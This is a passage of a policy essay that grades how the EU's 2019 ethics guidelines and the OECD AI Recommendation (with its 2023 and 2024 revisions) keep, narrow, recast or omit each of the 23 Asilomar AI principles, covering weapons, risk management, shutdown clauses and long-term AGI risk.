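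This goes further than Asilomar 18 in some ways and less far in others. Asilomar 18 says that an arms race in such weapons should be avoided. No country can avoid an arms race by itself, but the EU can adopt a legal position without waiting for others, and a ban would also cover a country that built the weapons without having a rival. By 2017 it may also have been late to try to avoid a race. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) reported that many AI experts feared one had already begun, and that the Pentagon had requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons in its 2017 budget.

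However, the experts only declared support for what Parliament wanted governments to do. None of the seven requirements mentions weapons, and an engineer at an arms company would find no question in the assessment list about whether to build one. The guidelines keep the theme but change the demand, so the grade is "recast". Anyone who thinks supporting a ban includes opposing an arms race could reasonably choose "kept".

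How much a ban would prohibit depends on how it defines the weapons. European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) gives the resolution's definition, which covers weapons that choose and attack individual targets without "meaningful human control" over those two steps. Remotely operated and merely automated weapons fall outside it. A weapon whose operator has two seconds to approve each target might also fall outside it, depending on what "meaningful" means. The paper uses this definition because it found none in documents that the EU's legislative bodies had adopted after July 2023.

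### The research principles

Most of Asilomar's five research principles, which AI4People had left out when it merged the six lists, are weak or missing in the guidelines. The exception is principle 1, that research should aim at beneficial intelligence. The experts saw AI as a means to human well-being, not an end in itself, and explicitly included researchers in their definition of the people they were addressing.

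Principle 2 would tie investment in AI to funding for research on its beneficial use. The experts advised readers to foster research that helps achieve the seven requirements, and to train people in AI ethics. This covers Asilomar's question about making systems robust and part of its question about values, but not its questions about prosperity under automation or the legal status of AI. The advice also doesn't require those who invest in AI to fund research. The experts may have left that condition out partly because the Commission had asked them for a separate document on policy and investment.

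Under principle 3, AI researchers and policymakers should have a healthy exchange. The expert group was such an exchange, but its guidelines do not call for one. The closest passages are about developers consulting the people affected by a system.

Principle 4 calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Trust and transparency appear throughout the EU text, but the trust is mostly the public's. Some critics of the draft argued that only people can be trusted, not machines. Smuha records that the experts responded by extending trustworthiness to everyone involved in building and using a system. This brought the text slightly closer to Asilomar, but the guidelines still allowed a laboratory to be open with its customers while telling other laboratories nothing.

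Principle 5, under which rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, is missing. The experts instead presented trustworthiness as a commercial advantage, which they called "responsible competitiveness". They hoped that people would more readily adopt AI they could trust, and that Europe would become a leader in it. In the draft they had written that "Europe can only broadcast its ethical approach to AI when competitive at global level". Smuha describes a worldwide "race for ethical leadership", which is nearly the reverse of the race to cut corners that worried the signatories at Asilomar.

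The two approaches could work together, but competition can replace cooperation only where customers can recognise safety. Suppose thorough testing costs a company €10 million. If buyers can tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one, and their trust brings in an extra €15 million, the company gains €5 million by testing. If they can't, it loses the €10 million, and a rival that skips the tests can undercut it. Principle 5 addresses the second case, which is probably more common for rare and complicated failures.

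Common standards can also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because no company loses by being careful if all of them have to be. Gasparotti and Hoffmann say the guidelines aim for an "ethical level playing field" within the EU. After the consultation, the experts also dropped the goal of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", so that their framework would cover foreign systems used there. But the guidelines are voluntary, and Gasparotti and Hoffmann doubted that they could create a level playing field by themselves. A company that expects its rivals to ignore the guidelines still has the same reason to cut corners.

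### What the EU text adds

The largest addition is non-discrimination. The Asilomar list never mentions discrimination or bias, and the word "fair" appears only once, in a question about updating legal systems. In the EU guidelines, avoiding unfair bias is part of one of the four principles and one of the seven requirements. Under the guidelines, developers should also make systems accessible to people regardless of disability and involve the people a system affects. Gasparotti and Hoffmann thought it unlikely that anyone could involve everyone affected, and wanted the experts to clarify when a bias counts as unfair. That question is hard because an AI system's usefulness depends on treating different cases differently.

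Care for the environment is also new. Asilomar's principles concern humanity, whereas the EU requirement extends to other living beings and to the resources an AI system uses, including electricity for training. Redress, a way for someone to challenge a decision and have the harm put right, is new too. Under Asilomar 7, the woman refused a loan might learn that mislabelled files caused the refusal, but only the EU text also calls for a procedure that could get her application reconsidered. Under the EU text, she should also know from the start that she is dealing with a machine, which no Asilomar principle requires.

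The experts also added a procedure for handling conflicts between principles, which commenters on the draft had requested. Face recognition, for example, might prevent crime but reduce privacy and liberty. Developers should acknowledge such a conflict, reason about it using evidence, and document their choice, for which they remain accountable. Gasparotti and Hoffmann wanted worked examples and thought developers should also tell the public how they had settled each conflict, since this would cost companies little.

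## What the OECD Recommendation of May 2019 kept and left out

Governments adopted the OECD Recommendation six weeks after the expert group presented the EU guidelines. Seventeen of the first eighteen Asilomar principles have a counterpart in the Recommendation, one more than in the guidelines. But it keeps only four of the eighteen in full, while the guidelines keep seven, mostly because many OECD clauses apply only as far as the context, an organisation's role or the state of the art allows. Two of the five long-term principles also have a counterpart, but neither counterpart mentions AGI, extinction or any other catastrophe.

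### From an expert group to forty-two governments

The OECD was considering a text of this kind before the Asilomar conference. At the end of a forum on AI in Paris on 17 November 2016, Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's division on digital economy policy, said the next steps were analysis and a broad discussion in 2017, followed by guidance or a draft Recommendation in 2018 if member countries agreed. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) also lists eight draft principles that came out of Japan's work for the G7: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Professor Susumu Hirano, who presented them, later sat on AIGO for Japan.

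Those eight principles overlap heavily with the OECD's five, and they were modelled on the OECD's privacy guidelines. The OECD's clauses on safety, transparency and accountability may therefore have a source that is older than the Asilomar list and much closer to the drafters. This makes convergence a more likely explanation than borrowing for most of what the Asilomar and OECD lists share.

The OECD's committee on digital economy policy agreed in May 2018 to set up AIGO. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the members, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a news item from the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC). Besides the government and European Commission delegates, the OECD lists 13 invited experts, four people from business, two each from trade unions and civil-society groups, and one from the internet's technical community. Russia,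 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had people in the group, but none of them adopted the Recommendation in May 2019.

AIGO met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. In November it formed two subgroups, one to describe what an AI system is and one to set out the stages of its life cycle. The group's final proposal was titled *Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI*. According to Wyckoff's summary, the group produced five principles, four recommendations on national policy and one on international cooperation.

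The final text has that same structure. The committee turned the proposal into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March, about a month after the experts had finished. The governments therefore seem to have kept the outline, though they may have changed the wording under it. The OECD Council adopted the text on 22 May. Six countries outside the OECD joined its 36 members, and AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

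A month later, at their Osaka summit, the G20's leaders "welcomed" a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation, according to the OECD. This brought in China, India and Russia, which had not adopted the original. Welcoming a text is a weaker commitment than adhering to it, because governments are not expected to do their utmost to implement what they have only welcomed. But the G20's welcome made the OECD's selection of subjects the common starting point for countries unlikely to have signed an open letter from an American non-profit.

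Trade unions got much of what they wanted. After AIGO's first meeting, TUAC called for people to stay in command of AI, a right to an explanation, and help for workers whose tasks AI changes. It complained that collective bargaining was missing from some of these debates. The 2019 text includes labour rights among the values to respect, calls for people to know when they are dealing with AI at work, and recommends a fair transition for workers, partly through "social dialogue" (talks between unions, employers and governments). The text has no equivalent of TUAC's demand for compulsory simulation and validation when developers test AI.

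The unions may not have caused all of this, because the preamble also cites a 2016 OECD ministerial statement on labour markets. Still, they had two members present with a written list of demands, an advantage the Future of Life Institute lacked.

### Grades for all twenty-three principles

The comparison uses the OECD's May 2019 wording. Clauses 1.1 to 1.5 are the principles for AI actors, and clauses 2.1 to 2.5 are the recommendations to governments.

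| Asilomar principle | OECD clause | Decisive words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, research goal | 1.1 | "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" | Kept |
| 2, research funding | 2.1 | Governments "should consider long-term public investment" | Narrowed |
| 3, science-policy link | 2.5 | "open multi-stakeholder initiatives" | Narrowed |
| 4, research culture | 2.2 | "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge, as appropriate" | Narrowed |
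| 5, race avoidance | 2.5 | Governments "should actively co-operate" | Recast |
| 6, safety | 1.4 | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Narrowed |
| 7, failure transparency | 1.4 | "analysis of the AI system's outcomes" | Narrowed |
| 8, judicial transparency | 1.3 | "understand the outcome" | Narrowed |
| 9, responsibility | 1.4, 1.5 | "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" | Kept |
| 10, value alignment | 1.2 | "respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | Recast |
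| 11, human values | 1.2 | "freedom, dignity and autonomy", "diversity" | Kept |
| 12, personal privacy | 1.2 | "privacy and data protection" | Recast |
| 13, liberty and privacy | 1.2 | "freedom", "privacy" | Narrowed |
| 14, shared benefit | 1.1, 2.4 | "inclusion of underrepresented populations" | Kept |
| 15, shared prosperity | 2.4 | "broadly and fairly shared" | Narrowed |
| 16, human control | 1.2 | "capacity for human determination" | Narrowed |
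| 17, non-subversion | 1.2 | AI actors should respect "democratic values" | Narrowed |
| 18, AI arms race | None | None | Absent |
| 19, capability caution | None | None | Absent |
| 20, importance | 2.4 | "prepare for the transformation of the world of work and of society" | Recast |
| 21, risks | 1.4 | "a systematic risk management approach" | Narrowed |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | None | None | Absent |
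| 23, common good | None | None | Absent |

Principle 13, on personal data and liberty, does not count as "kept" because it uses the verb "must" and none of the OECD clauses does. The OECD clause on human control is also weak. It offers the capacity for human determination only as an example of a safeguard, so a company could choose a different one and still comply.

The OECD text is closer to Asilomar's principle 17 than the EU guidelines are, because it covers the conduct of AI actors as well as the effects of their systems. However, it omits Asilomar's further requirement that the power of advanced AI should improve civic processes.

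The OECD Recommendation covers principle 10, on aligning a system's goals with human values, no better than the EU guidelines do. It defined an AI system as one that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition makes sense for a program that scores loan applications, but it hardly accounts for the problem that principle 10 addresses, where a system pursues something its designers never chose. Under the OECD's wording, the duty to respect human rights falls on people, and the system's objectives are whatever people gave it.

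The grade for principle 12 is probably the most debatable of the first eighteen. The clause mentions data protection but does not give people a right to see or control their data. The preamble cites the OECD's separate privacy guidelines, which do let people obtain data about themselves, so a lenient reader could grade it "narrowed".

### Research funding and the race to cut corners

Asilomar 2 and OECD clause 2.1 cover nearly the same research. The OECD clause includes both challenging technical issues and AI's social, legal and ethical implications, and it matches Asilomar 2 more closely than anything in the EU guidelines does.

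Asilomar principle 2 ties investment in AI to funding for research on its effects. A government that invests €200 million in AI for hospitals but nothing in studying what the AI does to patients and staff goes against this principle. Clause 2.1 of the OECD Recommendation only recommends that governments *consider* public investment in research and encourage private investment in it. The same government complies if it considers funding such research and decides against it. A private investor who funds no safety research doesn't breach the clause either, because it applies only to governments.

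The OECD Recommendation kept more of the two principles on scientific exchange than the EU guidelines did. Clause 2.5 recommends that governments encourage open initiatives across sectors and borders to build up expertise, and these would naturally include researchers. Clause 2.2 recommends ways of sharing "AI knowledge", which the OECD defined to include code, models, research and know-how. This covers part of the cooperative culture in principle 4, but sharing code doesn't ensure that laboratories trust each other. The OECD text probably kept more because it addresses governments, which can set up research networks, whereas the EU's experts were writing mainly for people who build or use AI systems.

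Race avoidance is harder to grade. Asilomar 5 and the OECD's clause 2.5 both contain the words "should actively cooperate", apart from a hyphen, but the phrase is common in diplomacy, so the match doesn't prove the OECD borrowed it. The OECD's clause is also addressed to governments rather than rival development teams.

Under clause 2.5, governments should promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, developed by consensus among many parties. Such standards could serve some of the same purpose by easing the pressure to cut corners. However, a standard that needs the agreement of all the competitors is likely to reflect what most of them already do, and the clause doesn't oblige anybody to follow it. The preamble also expresses a hope of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", much as the EU's experts hoped to profit from "responsible competitiveness".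 The grade is "recast" rather than "absent" mainly because of the technical standards.

The OECD had heard about an AI race before it adopted the Recommendation. At its 2016 forum, Cyrus Hodes, then of The Future Society, a think tank at Harvard, said that companies and governments were already racing globally to acquire AI and that the first to succeed might take everything. He later sat on AIGO, the OECD's expert group on AI, for the United Arab Emirates.

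### Finding out why a system failed and challenging what it decided

Under clause 1.3, people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, which no Asilomar principle provides for. They should also get plain information on the factors and logic behind it. Like the EU's right to an explanation, the clause mainly helps people about whom a system has made a decision, so it differs from Asilomar 7, though it may look like a stronger version of it.

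Asilomar 7 covers the question of why an AI system caused harm, which clause 1.3 hardly addresses. For example, if a delivery drone falls through a greenhouse, the greenhouse's owner has no decision to challenge, but she and anyone living under the same flight path will want to know whether the battery, the software or the weather brought it down.

The traceability duty in clause 1.4 is the better counterpart to Asilomar 7. It also covers harm from a system that worked as its makers intended, whereas the EU version concerns errors. It is narrower than Asilomar 7 because developers need only do what suits the context and the state of the art. It also doesn't require the analysis it supports to find the cause, so the drone's operator may have complied in full even if nobody can explain the drone's behaviour with the methods available at the time.

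The right to challenge an outcome probably came from the OECD's own discussions. Participants at the 2016 forum, held seven weeks before Asilomar, wanted people to be able to find out what AI systems infer about them and to question both the inferences and the resulting decisions. Some also preferred "explainability" to "transparency" because they thought code written by machines was becoming too complex for people to read. Both ideas are in the heading or text of clause 1.3.

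### Who shares the gains

The OECD text contains much more economics than the Asilomar list, but of Asilomar principles 14 and 15, only 14 survives more or less intact. It says that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Clause 1.1 of the OECD text covers beneficial outcomes, the inclusion of underrepresented groups and lower inequality, and clause 2.4 calls on governments to empower people to use AI.

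The two texts can still lead to different choices. Suppose a government can afford only one of two AI projects. One would give 10 million fairly comfortable people €100 a year each, and the other would give 1 million poor people €900 a year each. The first does better under Asilomar 14 because it benefits ten times as many people and creates slightly more in total, €1 billion against €900 million. The second does more to reduce inequality, which is one of the aims in clause 1.1. The OECD's idea of inclusive growth is about who gains as well as how many, but such conflicts seem rare enough to leave the grade at "kept".

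Asilomar 15 calls for the prosperity that AI creates to be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Under clause 2.4 of the OECD Recommendation, governments should aim to ensure that AI's benefits are "broadly and fairly shared". Economists and politicians often use this phrase, so it may not come from Asilomar. The OECD also added "fairly", dropped "all of humanity", and put the sentence in a recommendation about work and skills that governments are to follow in their national policies.

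A country could therefore replace call-centre workers abroad with AI, tax the companies that profit, divide the money among its own citizens and satisfy the clause. People at the 2016 forum had worried about this, expecting AI to hit labour in developing countries disproportionately while rich countries controlled the technology, patents and data. The 2019 preamble acknowledges that AI may have unequal effects between societies, but the only provision for poorer countries in the recommendations is a phrase that includes them in international cooperation. However, the clause is addressed to governments, which can tax and redistribute.

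### No clause on weapons

Principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, is the only one of the first eighteen with no counterpart in the OECD text. This subject too had come up in 2016, when some participants suggested that it might be necessary to prohibit autonomous weapons. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, recommended a British set of robotics principles under which people should not design robots as weapons. Hodes wanted governments to bring defence companies together to discuss the ethics of killer robots and drones.

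An autonomous weapon fits the OECD's definition of an AI system, since it makes decisions that affect a real environment in pursuit of an objective people gave it. The general clauses therefore apply to it on paper, though they fit awkwardly. Under clause 1.4, the weapon should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk, which can only mean a risk to people other than its intended targets. Its manufacturer should also respect human rights. Two countries could comply with all of these clauses while racing each other to build such weapons.

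The OECD did not explain why it left out lethal autonomous weapons. It probably did so because governments were already negotiating on them at the UN and because the OECD is an economic organisation. The EU's experts had no say over defence policy either, but they still included a passage supporting a ban.

### The long-term principles, one by one

**Capability caution (19).** The nearest wording is in the preamble, where the governments recognised that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee" and that trust matters for the spread of AI. The preamble doesn't warn against assuming an upper limit on what AI can do, so the principle is absent. The summary of the 2016 forum, however, includes a heading that there are few limits to what AI will be able to do. The heading echoes a talk in which Bryson also called AGI a myth, so it can't have been meant as a forecast of superintelligence.

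**Importance (20).** The OECD recast this principle, keeping the theme of preparing for profound change but making a different demand. The preamble describes AI's implications as "pervasive, far-reaching and global", and clause 2.4 calls on governments to prepare for the transformation of work and society. The preparations it lists are skills, training, support for workers who lose their jobs and cooperation with those affected. These are sensible responses to automation, but they fall short of the care and resources that Principle 20 calls for on the grounds that advanced AI could be a turning point in the history of life on Earth.

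**Risks (21)** is the only long-term principle with a serious case for having survived in substance, because clause 1.4 contains a general duty to manage risk. A longer discussion follows below.

The OECD Recommendation has no clause on recursive self-improvement (Asilomar Principle 22). Its general safety rules would apply to a self-improving system as to any other, but its idea of a lifecycle fits such a system badly, because the system might go through every stage from design to monitoring in an afternoon with no person involved.

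The OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* describes something superficially similar to recursive self-improvement, the subject of principle 22. It recounts how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed every earlier version within 40 days, and beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero improved quickly without human examples, but it became better at Go, not at building AI systems. The book also states that neural networks "modify their own code". Training actually adjusts the numbers inside a network and leaves the program that trains it unchanged. If networks did modify their own code, nearly every modern AI system would come close to the subject of principle 22.

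**Common good (23).** Clause 1.1, on benefits for people and the planet, expresses a general hope about AI but does not limit the purposes for which anyone may develop superintelligence. The OECD had already heard the fear behind principle 23, however. According to the summary of the 2016 forum, a few companies and governments might control AI, "have access to its super-human intelligence" and collect most of the benefits. The 2019 text addresses this only in general language about inequality and sharing.

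### Whether general risk management covers principle 21

Under clause 1.4, AI actors should continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase of a system's lifecycle, covering risks that include privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

The general clause is arguably enough. The word "including" leaves the list open, so catastrophes aren't excluded. Systematic risk management normally considers both likelihood and severity, much as principle 21 does, and the clause also covers dangers that arise during training. A company that believed its next system might cause a catastrophe could hardly claim to follow the clause while ignoring that possibility.

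The clause doesn't settle whose losses count. For example, a hypothetical company worth €10 billion might run an AI system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people.

| Whose loss | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | €10 billion, everything they have invested | €100,000 |
| Everyone, at €3 million per life | €3 trillion | €30 million |

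Owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so a company that manages risk as businesses usually do will see a reason to spend up to €100,000 on preventing the accident. Principle 21 refers to the impact of the risk without limiting it to the impact on the company, so the effort should reflect the €30 million, which is 300 times as much. For extinction the gap would be far larger. Clause 1.4 doesn't forbid the wider calculation, and a conscientious company might make it, but a company that counts only its own losses could argue that its approach is systematic too.

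Leaving out the class of risk makes this outcome more likely. Staff drawing up a list of risks will begin with the four the OECD named, which are familiar problems with specialists to handle them. The OECD stressed similar risks elsewhere that year. In his foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, Secretary-General Angel Gurría mentioned bias, privacy, inequality, climate change, market concentration and the digital divide. A manager who added human extinction to the list would have to justify it without support from the Recommendation.

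The second gap is that the five recommendations to governments include no advice to plan for serious accidents with AI. This matters because clause 1.4 is for AI actors, each according to its role and ability to act, and some dangers fall outside every actor's role, such as those that arise when many companies' systems interact. In clause 2.3, governments are to review their rules, but the stated purpose is "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

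Clause 1.4 allows everything principle 21 requires but puts very little pressure on anyone to do it, so "narrowed" is the right grade, and perhaps a generous one.

### Why the long-term principles are missing

The OECD was aware of AGI by 2016. *Technology Foresight Forum 2016*, its announcement of that year's forum, mentions a hypothetical AGI "in a more distant future" and the many issues it would raise, some of them familiar from science fiction. It then limits the event to "Applied AI", meaning systems for particular tasks. Speakers and delegates discussed AGI anyway, and several felt that policymakers could not ignore the possibility of it. Others wanted the discussion to be realistic about time scales, and pointed out that an intelligent system faces an inconceivably vast number of things it might think or do.

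The 2019 book likewise acknowledges AGI but postpones dealing with it. A box taken from a 2017 OECD publication reports broad agreement among experts that AGI, if it came, perhaps during this century, would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of AI. The chapter around the box concentrates on applications in use or foreseeable in the short and medium term. The OECD describes the scope of the whole book as "the present and near term" and states that it builds on AIGO's discussions. The committee that drafted the Recommendation cleared the book for release on 10 April 2019, after approving its own draft and before the Council's vote. The book also lists the Asilomar principles among existing initiatives.

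What happened inside AIGO is less clear. The subgroup that described AI systems wanted its description to suit "short- and long-term time horizons", so the distant future came up at least as a question of definition. Hodes had warned the 2016 forum about risks to "security and even humanity", and the group also had members from OpenAI and DeepMind, which were both openly trying to build AGI. The OECD's account of the four meetings doesn't mention AGI or record anyone proposing or opposing a clause on long-term risk. The documents show that the OECD's officials chose to set AGI aside in their analysis, but not that AIGO or the governments debated it and turned it down.

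Any further explanation is inference, but the OECD's economic mandate is an obvious candidate. The committee wanted a text that would promote trustworthy AI while preserving "economic incentives to innovate", and AIGO's task was to find principles that would encourage people to adopt AI. A warning that the technology might lead to catastrophe would have fit poorly with that task. But the mandate can't be the whole explanation, because it still allowed the OECD to include dignity, democratic values and the protection of natural environments.

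The need for unanimity probably mattered as well. The OECD Council normally adopts a Recommendation by agreement among all its members, and there was about a month to turn the experts' proposal into a draft that 36 governments could accept. A subject on which invited specialists had disagreed in 2016 would have been an obvious one to leave out. But the EU's expert group also worked by consensus and had a worse quarrel, and it still agreed to include a sentence about regular assessment.

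A more charitable explanation is that the drafters meant their general wording to cover future systems. They wanted the text to be flexible enough "to stand the test of time" and its description of an AI system to be technology-neutral. On this view, naming AGI in 2019 would have been as unwise as naming a particular programming method. This explains the omission of principle 22 quite well, because that principle concerns one specific kind of system. It explains the omission of principle 21 less well, because catastrophe is a kind of outcome and the text names other outcomes, from bias to job losses. The text also mentions details as specific as data trusts and small businesses.

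The OECD's view of the subject later changed. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) described a broad consensus among experts that people should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce its risks well in advance.

### How unusual the omission was

Surveys of AI guidelines from the same period suggest that the OECD was in the mainstream. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in most of them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes, from privacy to the promotion of human values.

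None of the three surveys lists existential risk as a main theme. Fjeld and colleagues had a subcategory for long-term effects, but it covers much more than extinction. The headings don't show how many documents mention existential risk in passing, because a sentence about it could easily be absorbed into "safety" or "non-maleficence", as Asilomar's own long-term principles were when AI4People merged the six lists. The surveys do show that a committee reading dozens of recent guidelines in 2019 could conclude that long-term risk was an optional subject.

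The OECD could have included a clause on long-term risks. Three days after its vote, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, published the *Beijing AI Principles* together with universities and companies. The *Beijing AI Principles* encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The research clause is as mild as the one in the EU's December draft, and it provides no funding and assigns the work to nobody. It still covers more of Asilomar's long-term concerns than the OECD text does, and the clause on racing is closer to Asilomar's principle 5 than anything the OECD or the EU's experts wrote.

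## Changes to the OECD and EU texts from 2020 to 2026

The OECD has revised its Recommendation twice since 2019, and in May 2024 it added a clause on overriding or shutting down AI systems that behave in undesired ways. The EU guidelines have not changed. EU rules now cover loss of control and self-replicating AI through a separate law, the AI Act of 2024, and a code of practice that companies have been able to sign since 2025. Neither the OECD nor the EU has adopted a counterpart to Asilomar principle 23.

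### A new definition of an AI system

The 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council changed the definition to a system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD made the change to keep the Recommendation technically accurate and to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

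The revised definition removes an obstacle to Asilomar Principle 10, on value alignment, by recognising that an AI system's objectives can be implicit. Suppose a video site trains its recommender system to maximise viewing time, and the system learns that angry viewers stay longest. Nobody at the company decided to make people angry, so the old definition hardly described what the system was doing. The new definition covers it, but a definition creates no duty, and developers still don't have to show that a system's implicit objectives are good. Principle 10 therefore remains classified as "recast".

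The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the new definition, as the OECD (2024) noted in its five-year review of the Recommendation.

### What governments told the OECD about risk

The OECD finished that review in April 2024, nine days before the Council revised the text again. The OECD concluded that the Recommendation was still "fit for purpose overall" but needed updating, mainly because of generative AI.

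For the review, the OECD had sent a questionnaire to government delegates in December 2023. In one question, delegates chose from a ready-made list the top five risks that generative AI poses to their country's national and regional goals. Most saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. Most also considered bias, discrimination and risks to safety major. Three governments named further risks: social disruption and polarisation, threats to security, and threats to human rights and democracy. The OECD's summary of the answers doesn't mention loss of control, catastrophe or extinction.

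Few governments answered the survey. The note to the chart of risks gives seven respondents (15% of the 46 adherents at the time), while the matching chart of opportunities has seventeen (37%). "Seven" may be a misprint for "seventeen", but even then most adherents did not answer. The question also favoured familiar harms, because an official thinking about national goals is more likely to think of fraud than of human extinction. The survey is therefore weak evidence that governments had considered long-term risk and dismissed it.

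Other answers came closer to Asilomar's concerns. Respondents widely rated the governance of advanced AI as the most important and most urgent priority, and rated aligning AI systems' objectives with human values nearly as high. One government thought the OECD should examine how well its principles address the risks of the most capable systems, known as frontier AI.

### The safety clause before and after May 2024

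The OECD Council adopted the second revision on 3 May 2024. It rewrote clause 1.4, on safety, and moved two of its three parts to clause 1.5, on accountability.

| Subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe operation | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Stopping a system | None | Systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
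| False information | None | Mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", where technically feasible |
| Traceability | Should allow analysis of a system's "outcomes" | Should allow analysis of a system's "outputs"; now in 1.5 |
| Named risks | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Harmful bias, safety, security, privacy, other human rights, labour rights and intellectual property; now in 1.5 |

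In its review, the OECD proposed the clause on stopping a system "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control" over AI systems. It called this risk a key topic of the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. A concern close to that of principle 22 thus reached the people revising the Recommendation more than seven years after the OECD's first forum on AI, and the documented route was this meeting of governments rather than the Asilomar list.

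Only the review mentions losing control. The adopted clause refers to systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" and, unlike the proposal, includes the qualification "as appropriate". An operator could argue that a shutdown mechanism isn't appropriate for its system, and the clause gives no test for deciding whether it is.

**Human control (16).** The new clause allows people to take back a decision they have delegated. Principle 16 also covers whether to delegate it at all, which the OECD text still does not address. In clause 1.2, "human agency and oversight" has replaced "human determination", but it is still only an example of a safeguard. The text is stronger than in 2019, but the grade stays at "narrowed".

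**Risks (21).** The revision also adds to the coverage of this principle, because a means of stopping a dangerous system is a form of mitigation. But the OECD did not tie the mitigation effort to the size of the risk or mention catastrophes. Its longer list of named risks now includes copyright but still omits extinction. This grade also stays at "narrowed".

Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, is the only one of the three whose grade changes, from "absent" to "recast". The OECD text now shares its aim of keeping systems under human control, but does so through a general provision for stopping any system that risks undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. Principle 22 requires strict measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves, whether or not they have misbehaved.

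The difference matters most for copying. If a program copies itself once an hour and every copy does the same, there are more than 16 million copies after 24 hours. An operator who can safely shut down any one of them has arguably done what clause 1.4 recommends, but can't control the total. Someone who thinks a shutdown mechanism is the core of any control measure could still defend the term "narrowed".

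One smaller change affects Asilomar 5, on avoiding a race to cut corners. Clause 1.5 now recommends that AI actors address risks partly by cooperating with one another, which is closer to Asilomar 5 than the 2019 text was. In the review, however, the OECD explained this as cooperation with suppliers, users, investors and research institutions, and did not mention rival developers. The grade therefore remains "recast", but only narrowly.

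The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" slightly weakens the counterpart to Asilomar 7. People hurt in a delivery drone crash want that outcome investigated, but the drone's outputs are its steering commands.

The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation lists no revision after May 2024 and has no clause on superintelligence, self-improvement or autonomous weapons. The committee responsible must report on the text again by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. Governments can act sooner, as they did in 2023, but are not required to.

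### What the OECD's experts on AI futures said

The OECD had meanwhile begun to study long-term risk outside the Recommendation. In October 2022, experts discussed possible milestones on the way to AGI (OECD, 2023). They expected one important milestone to involve systems that combine large models trained on unlabelled data with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties.

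The OECD then set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. Its three co-chairs are the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. Rossi helped organise the Asilomar conference, and Russell spoke on its superintelligence panel. People with Asilomar connections therefore held much more prominent positions in this group than in AIGO.

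The group's first large task was to rate 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions for importance and for how much governments could do about them. Members had to judge importance by weighing the size of an impact against its probability. This is the calculation in principle 21, used here to decide what governments should pay attention to.

According to the OECD (2024) summary of the September 2023 meetings, the early results showed "particular convergence on controlling dangerous models" while also limiting concentrations of power. Members seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do harm and that more controlled release might help. One of the undesirable futures that OECD staff derived from the survey was an international "race to the bottom on AI safety and ethics", which Asilomar principle 5 was written to prevent.

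Members disagreed about priorities. One wanted debates on AI's broad effects on society to come before narrower questions of safety, partly because countries in the global South have different needs. Another replied that safety work would help governments regulate. Some suspected that members had rated safety highly because the idea was familiar, which would make the survey a poor guide to less familiar dangers.

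By August 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, from which the group chose a top ten of each (OECD, 2024). The OECD published the choices that November in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. Loss of control is not one of the ten risks listed in the accompanying article, *AI’s potential futures*. The closest is "misaligned objectives", which the OECD illustrates with a program that learns to repeat past discrimination when it screens job applicants. The OECD adds that misalignment could have catastrophic consequences as AI becomes more autonomous.

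Competitive races, which could lead companies and countries to put speed before safety, are third on the same list. The ten recommended policies include cooperation to reduce such races and funding for safety research that covers alignment with human values. These two policies are closer to Asilomar Principles 2, 5 and 10 than anything in the Recommendation is. But they are advice from a policy paper published six months after governments last revised the Recommendation.

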